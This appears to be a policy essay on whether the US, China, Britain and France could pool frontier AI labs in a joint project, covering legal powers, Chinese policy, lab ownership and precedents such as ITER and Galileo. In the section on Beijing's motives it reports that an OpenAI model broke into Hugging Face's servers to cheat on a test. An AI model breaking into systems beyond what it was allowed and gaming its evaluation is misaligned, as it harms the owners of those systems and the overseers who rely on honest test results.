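Even the Defense Production Act depends on regular renewal. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and agencies could not place new priority-rated contracts during that time, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Congress then extended it to January 2026 and later to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so using it after that date would require another renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would add five years. Aggressive use of the Act could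 make renewal harder. After Hegseth's threat, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning the Act on American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)).

Congress also controls federal spending, and it has used that power to limit cooperation with China. Since 2011 its spending laws have barred NASA from bilateral work with Chinese organisations without special clearance. A joint AI lab would need tens of billions of dollars a year, and a hostile committee could add a similar restriction on it to a spending bill.

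A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if everyone attends. Presidents often avoid this by asking both houses of Congress for ordinary majorities or by signing an executive agreement on their own authority. An executive agreement would probably be enough to announce a project and appoint its American directors, but the next president can undo it on the same authority. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their large training runs and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

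### Paying for consent

A president who can't take over a lab can still offer it a deal. During the Second World War, the US government needed DuPont, a chemical company, to build and run the plutonium works at Hanford. DuPont was reluctant but agreed to do it for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, on the understanding that it could leave after the war. The government got the skill of DuPont's engineers as well as the plant, and DuPont left once the war was over.

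AI companies would want more than a token payment, but Washington can also offer electricity, building permits, export licences, large contracts and protection from lawsuits. A merger of rival labs could break antitrust law, but a permanent provision of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they make voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence.

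An essay in the Cairo Review predicts that Washington will proceed in stages, starting with testing and reporting, then conditions on release, and then secure facilities and priority access to hardware. Labs would stay private but come to resemble defence contractors. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill mentions "potential nationalization", which the essay interprets as contingency planning. A takeover would raise too many questions about compensation, liability and ownership of ideas to settle quickly.

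In early June Trump expressed interest in public equity stakes in the leading labs. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, writes in The Wire China that his administration was reportedly discussing stakes with OpenAI and others before their stock-market listings. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders supports a public fund that would share AI profits with citizens, and OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed similar ideas. No purchase has been announced, and no court has had to consider such stakes. Zhang objects that a government with shares in a lab may hesitate to regulate it.

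Buying a stake in a lab would also give a government less control than it might expect. When the US government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it got no seat on the board. If directors gave a company's main asset to a foreign project at a minority shareholder's request, the other shareholders would probably sue. A "golden share" gives a government more control because it carries special vetoes. Washington obtained one in US Steel in 2025, but as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, and a lab that doesn't need approval for a sale has less reason to grant one.

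The least forceful instrument of 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company that ignored it would break no law. Its main outcome so far is further talks between officials and the signatories. It doesn't oblige anyone to share a model, but it shows that a president can get six competitors to sign the same text. A joint project might well begin with a similar signing, provided that contracts and money followed.

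### Britain and France

A British government with a solid majority faces far fewer actors who can block it than an American president does. On Saturday 12 April 2025 ministers recalled Parliament because Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. Both houses passed a law that day letting ministers direct the company's operations, with criminal penalties for disobedience. The government didn't take ownership at that point. This was as fast as anything Beijing did in the Manus or Nvidia cases.

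The same method would work much less well on Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Google bought it in 2014, and Britain's main law for reviewing foreign takeovers doesn't cover deals that old. Parliament could pass a new law, but Google, unlike the owner of the blast furnaces in Scunthorpe, could move the work abroad by storing weights in another country and having staff in California train its Gemini models. Washington could also intervene. If it sent Google a letter like the one about Fable 5, DeepMind's British researchers would count as foreign nationals and could lose access to their own model. Britain can therefore seize an office and perhaps some computers, but it needs Google's consent, and probably the US government's, to contribute a working lab.

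France's leading developer, Mistral, is a French company with a large foreign shareholding. The Dutch chip-machinery maker ASML bought about 11 per cent in September 2025, and American venture funds had invested earlier. The French government can block a non-European buyer from taking control, but this is again only a power to prevent something. Nationalising Mistral would require an act of parliament and fair compensation in advance under the Declaration of 1789, which is still part of French constitutional law. The Constitutional Council rejected President Mitterrand's nationalisation law in January 1982, partly over the compensation. Parliament passed a corrected version within a month, so the main effect of the ruling was to raise the compensation rather than to delay nationalisation. A small state share with special vetoes, like Beijing's in ByteDance, could also conflict with European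 law. In 2002 the EU's highest court ruled against the golden share that France held in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine.

### What a vote in the legislature adds

A contribution approved by Congress would take months or years to arrange, and undoing it would also be slow, because repeal requires both houses and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Congress can also limit a president's power to withdraw. In December 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress, though that law hasn't been tested in court. Companies that had signed contracts could also sue if the government broke them. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court let savings banks sue for breach of contract after Congress changed rules that the government had promised them.

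Political scientists disagree about whether democracies generally keep their promises better than other governments do, and a vote in Congress doesn't guarantee payment. The United States and China are both members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. The US administration asked Congress for about $160 million for the project for 2008 and received about $11 million. The United States remained a member and was still legally committed to the project, but its contribution nearly disappeared. A joint AI lab could fall out of date in a single year of such underfunding. Legislative approval therefore protects a project better against a change of president than against a change of mind in Congress, unless Congress provides the money for several years at once.

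### From decision to transfer

The comparison below assumes a project shared by the two countries and a lab whose owners would prefer to stay out.

| Step | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to join | A president can sign an executive agreement alone; a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present | The top leadership can decide in one meeting |
| Find the money | Congress must appropriate it | The leadership can direct state funds and banks, and the legislature rarely resists |
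| Approach the labs | Requests, private letters, contracts and voluntary accords | Private meetings, backed by control over licences, chips and travel |
| Stop a release or sale | Same day for Fable 5, on an untested legal theory | About four months to issue the Manus order; far less for the H200 restriction |
| Stop training at home | Uncertain without a new law; using the Defense Production Act to control chips would invite a court case | Very likely for work that officials can see |
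| Permit technology to go abroad | A Commerce Department licence, unless Congress objects | The government approves its own plan |
| Take the company from unwilling owners | Needs a statute, just compensation and probably a win in court | The constitution allows it with compensation, and owners would probably sign first |
| Bring the staff | Pay and persuasion; they can resign | Officials can restrict travel and lean on employers, but can't easily measure effort |
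| Withdraw later | The next president can end an executive agreement; a statute needs repeal, though Congress can cut the money | The leadership can reverse itself without a vote |

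## Whether China's leaders would agree to share control

Xi Jinping could probably put a Chinese lab into a joint project quickly, but only if he wanted to. So far his officials have mostly used their power over AI companies to keep technology in Chinese hands. They made Meta give up Manus, and they kept Nvidia's H200 out of the country for about six months even though Chinese labs were keen to buy it. Neither case gives much reason to think Beijing would use that power to put a lab under an organisation it runs jointly with Washington.

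Concentrated power also makes it harder to change the leader's mind. China may have only one real veto player on this question, Xi, but nobody can overrule him. A US president who dislikes a joint project may lose the next election or give way to sustained pressure from Congress, voters or the labs. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" the industry, according to Hajdari's *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). Chinese researchers would take a considerable risk if they petitioned Xi in public.

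Beijing's firm control over its labs could even make it less willing to share them. If a lab already does most of what the leadership asks, Beijing would mainly lose control by sharing it with a rival. Washington, by contrast, might gain influence over a lab by moving it into a project with government directors, since the Pentagon couldn't get Anthropic to lift two restrictions on its models. This is speculative, and American officials currently want a lead over China rather than a partnership with it.

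### Objections in the official texts

Chinese leaders wanted to depend less on foreign technology long before the current AI boom. In 2018 Xi told the country's top scientists that China could not get core technologies by asking for them, buying them or begging. In April 2025 he told a Politburo study session on AI that China should build basic hardware and software that are *zizhu kekong*, usually translated as "self-reliant and controllable". Officials use the phrase for technology that no foreign government can cut off, which in practice means technology that Chinese organisations design, make and maintain.

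When Xi speaks to foreign audiences, he tends to talk about control in a different sense. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and always under human control. The danger there is that people lose control of a machine, whereas the danger behind self-reliance is that Americans control something China needs. A joint project might reduce the first danger while increasing the second.

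Under Goldstein and Salib's plan for OpenSeek, China would receive a copy of every model, and the United States could not take those copies back. But the United States could still withhold the next model, stop supplying chips or withdraw its staff. To protect itself against this, China would have to keep its own labs and chip industry going. Forethought's plan would make that much harder because members would have to stop frontier training at home.

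Self-reliance has always allowed some foreign technology, as the limited H200 purchases show. Beijing seems to accept temporary dependence if it helps Chinese companies catch up. Chinese leaders could therefore defend a joint project at home more easily as a temporary way to learn than as a permanent replacement for Chinese labs, though the temporary version would worry Washington more.

China's leaders could separately object on grounds of sovereignty, over who makes the rules. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Beijing submitted it again to a UN commission in *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025). In it, Beijing cites risks that are hard to foresee and asks countries to give development and security equal weight. Beijing also says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its social system, and rejects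 exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. Forethought's plan has a founding group of US allies, an American majority of the votes and limits on what members may train, so Chinese diplomats could object to it in almost the same words as the Initiative. OpenSeek would treat the US and China as equals, so it is easier to reconcile with the Initiative, though the rest of the world might well call it an exclusive group.

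A jointly trained model would also have to satisfy China's rules on political content. Under the interim measures of 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to overthrow the state. Goldstein and Salib propose tuning a separate version of the model for each political system. But Chinese rules also cover the training data. Under a technical standard published in 2024, developers should sample each source of data and drop the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful, which includes politically forbidden material. An American lab's collection of web pages probably wouldn't pass. Beijing wrote the rules and could exempt the joint lab, so they would complicate the project but need not prevent it.

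Agreeing on what a model should refuse to do may be the harder problem, as it was between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In a joint lab, American engineers would help decide what the Chinese government's model will and won't do for Chinese police and soldiers. Later tuning can change some of this behaviour, but Chinese officials would have to trust that no unwanted behaviour remained hidden in the model.

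Finally, Beijing suspects that safety proposals are partly meant to hold China back. In the Shanghai speech, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". American officials have given Beijing grounds for this suspicion. Hajdari notes that on 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to describe foreign attempts to build rival AI systems as a waste of time and resources. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he said "whoever wins SI wins". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. A Chinese official who heard this and then received an American proposal to halt large training runs in China would probably compare the proposal with the chip controls.

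This evidence comes from public documents and speeches, and governments exaggerate their principles before a negotiation. Beijing, for example, complains about American export controls but has many of its own. The documents and speeches are better evidence of which proposals Chinese negotiators would attack than of what Xi would finally accept.

### What Beijing might gain

The most obvious gain is computing power, which OpenSeek would split equally. Bessent told CNBC in November that Chinese companies were placing few orders for the H200 as China tried to build up its own chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The few orders may reflect Beijing's limits on purchases more than the labs' demand, since the labs' orders were very large until Beijing intervened in January. But they suggest that the leadership would give up some computing power to protect its chipmakers, which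 makes American chips a weaker inducement than the labs' demand implies.

The further behind China is, the more it would gain from access to better models, but estimates of the gap differ. Hajdari cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The points appear to be ratings from blind comparisons by users, in which case the usual formula implies that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. But these comparisons are a poor test of difficult research or cyber operations, and the figure predates Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chinese leaders will see little reason to share control if they believe they have nearly caught up. If they believe they are falling far behind, they will want to join, but the Americans will then have less reason to let them in.

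Status would matter too. Xi likes to describe China as a responsible major country, and a lab with half its directors from Beijing would put China on an equal footing with America more plainly than any summit communiqué. But he has also presented himself as a spokesman for developing countries, and they might resent a private arrangement between the two richest AI powers.

Beijing's strongest reason to join may be fear of what happens in American labs. In the Shanghai speech Xi said that governments must keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control", and China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025 also covers AI that escapes human control. Hajdari recounts that an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. Chinese regulators can review Chinese models before release, but they had no authority over that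 one. If a much more capable American system escaped human control, China's domestic rules would not help. A joint project would give Beijing influence over how Americans build such systems, which it could not gain by acting alone.

Outsiders don't know how strongly Xi feels this fear. If it's mild, he can wait, let American companies take the risks and copy what works. A severe accident could quickly change his judgement, and in China's system that alone would be enough to change policy. For now, he seems much more likely to agree to a project that adds to Chinese labs' work than to one that replaces the labs.

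### The organisation China did propose

Beijing has its own international AI organisation, so its idea of cooperation is fairly concrete. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that each member would develop AI in line with its own circumstances, and that Beijing emphasised sovereignty and equality from the start. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The United States, Britain and the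 EU have stayed out.

The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) writes that WAICO has only two organs, a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. The RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of this requires members to hand over weights, researchers or chips, or to stop training models. When Xi launched the organisation, he offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years and promised 30 countries an AI weather-warning system. China would be giving away courses and finished products while keeping its labs.

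Critics think WAICO's main purpose is to protect national sovereignty. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* that China's multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", under which governments run their digital affairs largely free of international human rights law. Whatever Beijing's motives, WAICO is designed to protect national control. It could still grow, since its agreement lets the Council set up subsidiary bodies and allows any state to join, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). A joint research programme is therefore possible under the agreement, but China would be pooling its labs with countries that have little frontier AI research to contribute.

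Beijing has responded to Western calls for a slowdown in much the same way. Hajdari, writing in July, found no sign that China wanted to slow down. Chinese officials had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and backed a UN resolution, but they kept building Chinese standards and alliances. In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". This is hardly a firm refusal to slow down, and as far as the public record shows, no one has made him a formal offer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump told his audience in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Beijing therefore has not had to say what it would do if Washington were willing.

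### The dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue in which they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also published different names for the dialogue. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

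Progress since then has been slow. In September both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that by the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November they had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, whose scope was still unclear. The weaker wording may only reflect the reporter's caution, but there was still no working hotline. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that a key test would be whether officials could turn the leaders' earlier agreements into working arrangements.

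Xi and Trump met for about an hour. In the Chinese account, published by Xinhua and carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account did not mention the chip restrictions that Washington had announced three days earlier, though Beijing had already threatened countermeasures. Frudd reports that Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

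The best-known result, that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, comes from Bessent's television interview. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower commitment that the White House put in writing.

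None of these public accounts mentions developing models jointly. The leaders may have discussed it privately, but the agenda in these accounts is much more limited. Two governments can tell each other about accidents and compare tests while each keeps all its labs.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December and are expected to discuss AI regulation, according to aktiencheck's *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). China is also tightening its own controls. From 29 December, companies will need a licence to export certain walking robots and related software. Restrictions on some AI products are expected to follow, according to the same article, which cites Reuters. Beijing could license exports to a joint lab, but a government about to share its most advanced models would probably not start by restricting robot exports.

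### Sharing a fusion reactor

China has accepted shared control of advanced technology before. The best example is ITER, the fusion reactor in France. China joined the negotiations in 2003 and signed the agreement in 2006. The EU bears about 45 per cent of the construction cost, and the other six members (China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) bear about 9 per cent each. The members pay mostly in kind, by making components whose values they agreed beforehand and shipping them to the site.

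China accepted limits on its sovereignty when it joined the ITER fusion project. It pays a small share of the cost and cannot direct the project alone. The machine is in France, and French nuclear regulators can stop work on it. The agreement barred members other than the host from leaving during the first ten years, and a member that leaves later still owes its contribution to construction.

China has also delivered superconducting cable, magnet supports and power equipment, and in April 2025 an institute in Hefei finished the last of the feeders that carry electricity and coolant to the magnets. The same institute built one of the reactor's giant ring magnets under contract for Europe. The worst manufacturing faults, in the vacuum vessel and its thermal shields, involved parts from other members.

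The United States has been a less steady partner in ITER than China. It helped start the project in the 1980s, left in 1998 after Congress refused to continue, and came back in 2003. Congress then cut almost all of the US contribution for 2008. A single decision in Beijing committed China to the project, and later leaders kept to it. This record counts against the view that Chinese ideas about sovereignty would make China the unreliable member of a scientific project.

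But ITER was an unusually good bargain for China. For about 9 per cent of the cost, China gets access to all the technology the project generates, and it has never had to stop its own fusion work. Its EAST reactor in Hefei began operating in 2006, the year it signed the ITER agreement. In 2025 state-owned companies and other investors set up a national fusion company with capital of 15 billion yuan. Chinese engineers can take what they learn in France back to these projects. ITER is good evidence that Beijing will join a shared project while keeping its own programme, but we can't infer from it that Beijing would close that programme.

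A frontier lab also differs from ITER in what the members stand to lose. Commercial fusion power is still decades away on most estimates, and ITER has no direct military use. ITER was originally due to start its reactor in 2016 and now plans to begin research operations in 2034. That delay is embarrassing for a fusion experiment, but an AI lab would be far behind its competitors after one year. ITER's members can also make a magnet at home without revealing how the rest of their industry works, whereas a lab's engineers would have to explain their methods to the people running a training run in order to contribute to it.

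### Galileo and the weapons laboratories

China's participation in Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, ended much less well. In 2003 China became the first country outside the EU to join, and it pledged 200 million euros. Its officials hoped for a significant role, and a Chinese agency got a seat in the organisation that managed the development phase. At the end of 2006 the EU closed that organisation and gave China no seat in its successor. European governments also kept China out of Galileo's encrypted service for police and armed forces. After a plan for private financing collapsed in 2007, they took over the funding and reserved the main contracts for European companies.

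China had launched the first satellites of its own system, Beidou, before it joined Galileo. It later expanded Beidou from a regional to a global system, chose frequencies that overlapped with those of Galileo's encrypted service, and completed the network in 2020. It is hard to say which side let the other down, because the Europeans withheld the part of Galileo that mattered most for security, but China had kept Beidou going throughout and might have expanded it anyway.

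Judging by Galileo, Beijing would probably not stay long in a joint AI project as a junior member with access only to the less sensitive half. AI would also be harder to divide. Galileo's operators can give everyone an open signal and keep the encrypted one for themselves, but the same model weights that help a company write software can help an army break into a network. A joint lab would therefore have trouble offering China full commercial access without the military benefits.

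The exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s are a closer match for the secrecy of an AI lab. From about 1994, scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American weapons laboratories, met scientists from the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons to discuss how to verify arms-control agreements and guard nuclear material. In July 1998, at an institute in Beijing, the two sides demonstrated equipment for protecting and accounting for such material. Chinese leaders had evidently decided that scientists who did their most secret work could work with Americans if the subject was narrow enough.

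The exchanges collapsed in 1999, when a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, though several American specialists disputed much of the committee's report. Spying allegations involving Nvidia similarly troubled relations in November 2026. China's foreign ministry called the allegations a smear, and Bessent said Trump and Xi hadn't discussed them.

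Cooperation on nuclear security recovered over the following years, and in 2016 the two governments opened a training centre for it in Beijing. Throughout, the scientists dealt with locks, sensors and inventories, and warhead design was off limits. Officials in an AI dialogue could likewise compare safety tests without discussing how their labs train models, but the staff of a joint lab would need to share training methods from the start.

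## Founders, investors and local governments in Chinese AI

If Xi offered a Chinese lab to a joint project, most of it would belong to other people. A founder would lose his company, shareholders would expect compensation, and a city might lose a business it had helped to finance. None of them could overrule Xi, and few would openly refuse him. But they could affect how soon and how much of the lab joined. How they could do this depends a good deal on who owns the lab.

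### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held nearly 90 per cent of the company before it accepted any outside money, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. When the company raised roughly 51 billion yuan in June 2026, Liang was the largest investor, putting in about 20 billion. A source in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) said this would let him keep steering the company.

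Most outside investors in DeepSeek's funding round had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages instead of becoming direct shareholders. They gave up voting rights and agreed to hold their stakes for five years, unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which two central ministries set up in January 2025. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* relays a report that the fund invested directly, kept its votes and accepted no lock-up. The fund had at one point planned to lead the round but contributed only about $150 million, or 2 per cent of the money. The central government therefore has a formal but very small vote in DeepSeek.

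In October DeepSeek raised about 105.5 billion yuan more, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion). A second partnership now holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, according to company records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The partnership's 31 new members include Tencent, the battery maker CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that these members have no votes either. A company that Liang owns almost entirely holds 0.0001 per cent of the partnership but runs it as general partner.

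State-owned investors supplied about 27 per cent of the money in this second round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as summarised in Chinese by the technology outlet Zhidongxi. The whole round bought about 17 per cent of DeepSeek, so the state investors received a little under 5 per cent of the company, almost all of it without voting rights. This excludes any state money inside the private funds.

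A transfer would therefore take much more from Liang than from the state. The Hurun rich list put his fortune at 280 billion yuan in October, the seventh largest in China, and most of it is presumably DeepSeek shares. He would also lose the freedom to choose what the lab works on. He has promised investors that DeepSeek will keep pursuing artificial general intelligence and developing open-source technology. He could still pursue general intelligence in a joint lab, but two governments that had pooled their best models would be unlikely to let him publish them.

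The outside investors would lose the stock-market listing they expect. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) reports market talk that DeepSeek will apply to Shanghai's STAR Market by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. These investors have no votes, so they could complain to officials but could not block a sale.

In theory, DeepSeek is the easiest leading Chinese lab to contribute, because Beijing would mainly need Liang's consent. That will be less true once the public owns shares in it. Beijing could also afford to pay him a fair price, since DeepSeek's valuation is about a tenth of Anthropic's last valuation as a private company. The money would have to come from outside the national AI fund, though, because DeepSeek's valuation is more than ten times the fund's initial capital of 60 billion yuan.

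Liang might even want to join. He told investors in May that DeepSeek was interested only in what makes its models more intelligent, and for that he needs chips. During the four months of the second round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times what buyers pay in most countries. A joint project could give him a legal supply of American computing power, which he can otherwise get only at a very high price. This is a guess from his stated priorities, since nobody has reported his views on such a project.

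### Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019. The investor site Caproasia lists Tang Jie, one of those researchers, and Liu Debing, the chairman, as its main controlling shareholders. Its backers also include Alibaba, Tencent and local government funds, according to The Exchange Asia's *China’s AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers*. Zhipu and MiniMax have also had public shareholders since they listed in Hong Kong. Chan (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* that early investors became free to sell when their lock-ups ended in July.

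Compensating all these people fairly would be difficult because the shares are volatile. In mid-June the stock market valued Zhipu at $95 billion, more than DeepSeek's valuation at the time, and MiniMax at $17.7 billion. Both fell sharply afterwards, partly because early investors sold. A cheap new DeepSeek model pushed them down again in September, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Moving the valuation date by a few months could change the total compensation by tens of billions of dollars, and a rumour of a state takeover would also move the share prices.

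The government would also have to replace the money that investors provide. Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025 and a net loss of 4.7 billion yuan. By the end of June 2026 it had spent 93 per cent of the proceeds of its January listing, and in July it announced plans to sell HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) of new shares, according to 聯合新聞網's *智譜上市半年迎首批限售股解禁 擬募314億港元加碼AI布局*. If Zhipu joined a project run by two governments, it could no longer sell shares on the promise of future profits, and somebody else would have to cover its losses.

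Shareholders of a listed lab can slow major decisions through ordinary company procedure. When Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, proposed to issue shares in Shanghai, the plan needed a special resolution of the shareholders and approval from the securities regulator and the Shanghai exchange, according to its June filing. Handing over the whole business would also need a shareholder vote, which Hong Kong's listing rules require when a company disposes of most of its business. The company would first have to send shareholders a detailed account of the deal.

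Shareholders would probably approve the transfer. On 7 July, just before the lock-up ended, institutions with nearly 70 per cent of the cornerstone investors' shares due to be unlocked said they would keep holding, according to the Beijing News's *解禁日临近，智谱获近七成基石投资者表态长期持有* (2026). One of them manages a fund whose main backers are state investors, including the city of Beijing's AI fund. Holders like these are unlikely to vote against a plan from the top leadership. The procedure would delay the transfer by some months and prevent Beijing from keeping it secret, but it probably wouldn't stop it.

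Moonshot is still private. Investors valued it at $35 billion in 2026, and it was seeking a $50 billion valuation in a last round before listing, according to City News Service's *DeepSeek Nears Massive 100 Billion Yuan Funding Round*. Venture investors often negotiate the right to veto a company's sale, so Moonshot's backers may be able to hold out for a price close to the one they hoped for.

One of those backers is reportedly Alibaba, which also has stakes in MiniMax and Zhipu. Angela Huyue Zhang notes in The Wire China that Alibaba paid for some of its investments partly in cloud computing credits, which tie the start-ups to its machines. A lab that joined the project might have to move its work to other data centres first, or keep renting from Alibaba, a competitor outside the project.

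### Labs inside Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

Teams inside much larger companies develop Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Hunyuan. Beijing would have to decide what belonged to each lab before contributing it, so transferring shares would not be enough. At ByteDance, for example, it would have to decide which chips and data went with the lab, and which of the engineers who work on both the models and the apps.

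The parent companies would lose more than just their AI teams. Alibaba uses Qwen to sell cloud services, and Tencent builds its models into WeChat. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) recounts that in May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of Doubao for business customers by 99 per cent, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Companies that charge so little for their models presumably expect to make their money from other products. Much of a lab's value to its parent therefore comes through those products, where it would be hard to measure. The parent would want to keep at least a copy of the model and enough people to improve it, but it would then still have much of a frontier lab.

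Foreigners own large parts of these groups. ByteDance has said that global institutional investors hold about 60 per cent of it, and the Dutch investment company Prosus was still Tencent's largest shareholder in 2025, with a little under a quarter of its shares. Alibaba and Tencent are registered in the Cayman Islands and control parts of their Chinese business through contracts, so Beijing could take a lab out of the group without taking any foreign-owned shares.

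These shareholders could complain, but the group's own managers could more easily delay the lab's separation. They know how the systems fit together, and any official who wanted to separate the lab would depend on their advice. They could truthfully say that the work would take a long time, since companies often need a year or more to separate a division even when they want to sell it.

### State money from many governments

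The Chinese state already finances a large share of the country's start-ups. Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the committed capital that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent of the value of Chinese venture capital in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023, as both governments tightened their rules.

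Many different governments provide this money, so a transfer may not be as easy as the state negotiating with itself. The industry and finance ministries set up the national AI fund. Less than a year later, the NDRC and the finance ministry launched the NDRC's own venture fund of 100 billion yuan, much of which was divided among three regional funds. Such government funds have gathered 7.7 trillion yuan in commitments over two decades, and Wang notes that the managers of the national ones rarely invest directly. They often leave the choice of companies to regional governments or private fund managers.

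Local governments that invest in a lab want jobs, tax revenue and some of the credit. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) treats Zhipu's stock market listing as the city's own success, saying that it "firmly establishes Beijing at the forefront" of the world's AI race. Zhipu's local government backers have also helped it win contracts with state-owned companies. A city that has done this much for a lab has reason to bargain before giving it up.

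### Bargaining below the top

Political scientists call this kind of bargaining *fragmented authoritarianism*. The idea goes back to Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of how China made energy decisions. They argued that the top leaders could set a direction, but the ministries and provinces below them then had to bargain over how to carry it out. A province has the same rank as a ministry, so neither can give the other binding orders.

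The Three Gorges dam, one of their cases, is a good example. In 1984 the central government approved in principle a reservoir with a water level of 150 metres. The city of Chongqing, upstream, asked for 180 metres so that large ships could reach its port. After years of further study, the legislature approved a plan in 1992 with a level of 175 metres. Chongqing was only one of many critics and didn't try to stop the dam, but it got most of the change it wanted.

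A decision to contribute an AI lab would likewise leave plenty to bargain over: which lab to choose, what to pay its owners, which ministry to put in charge and where to locate the Chinese part of the project. If the leadership chose Zhipu, for instance, the city of Beijing could reasonably ask to host the site in return.

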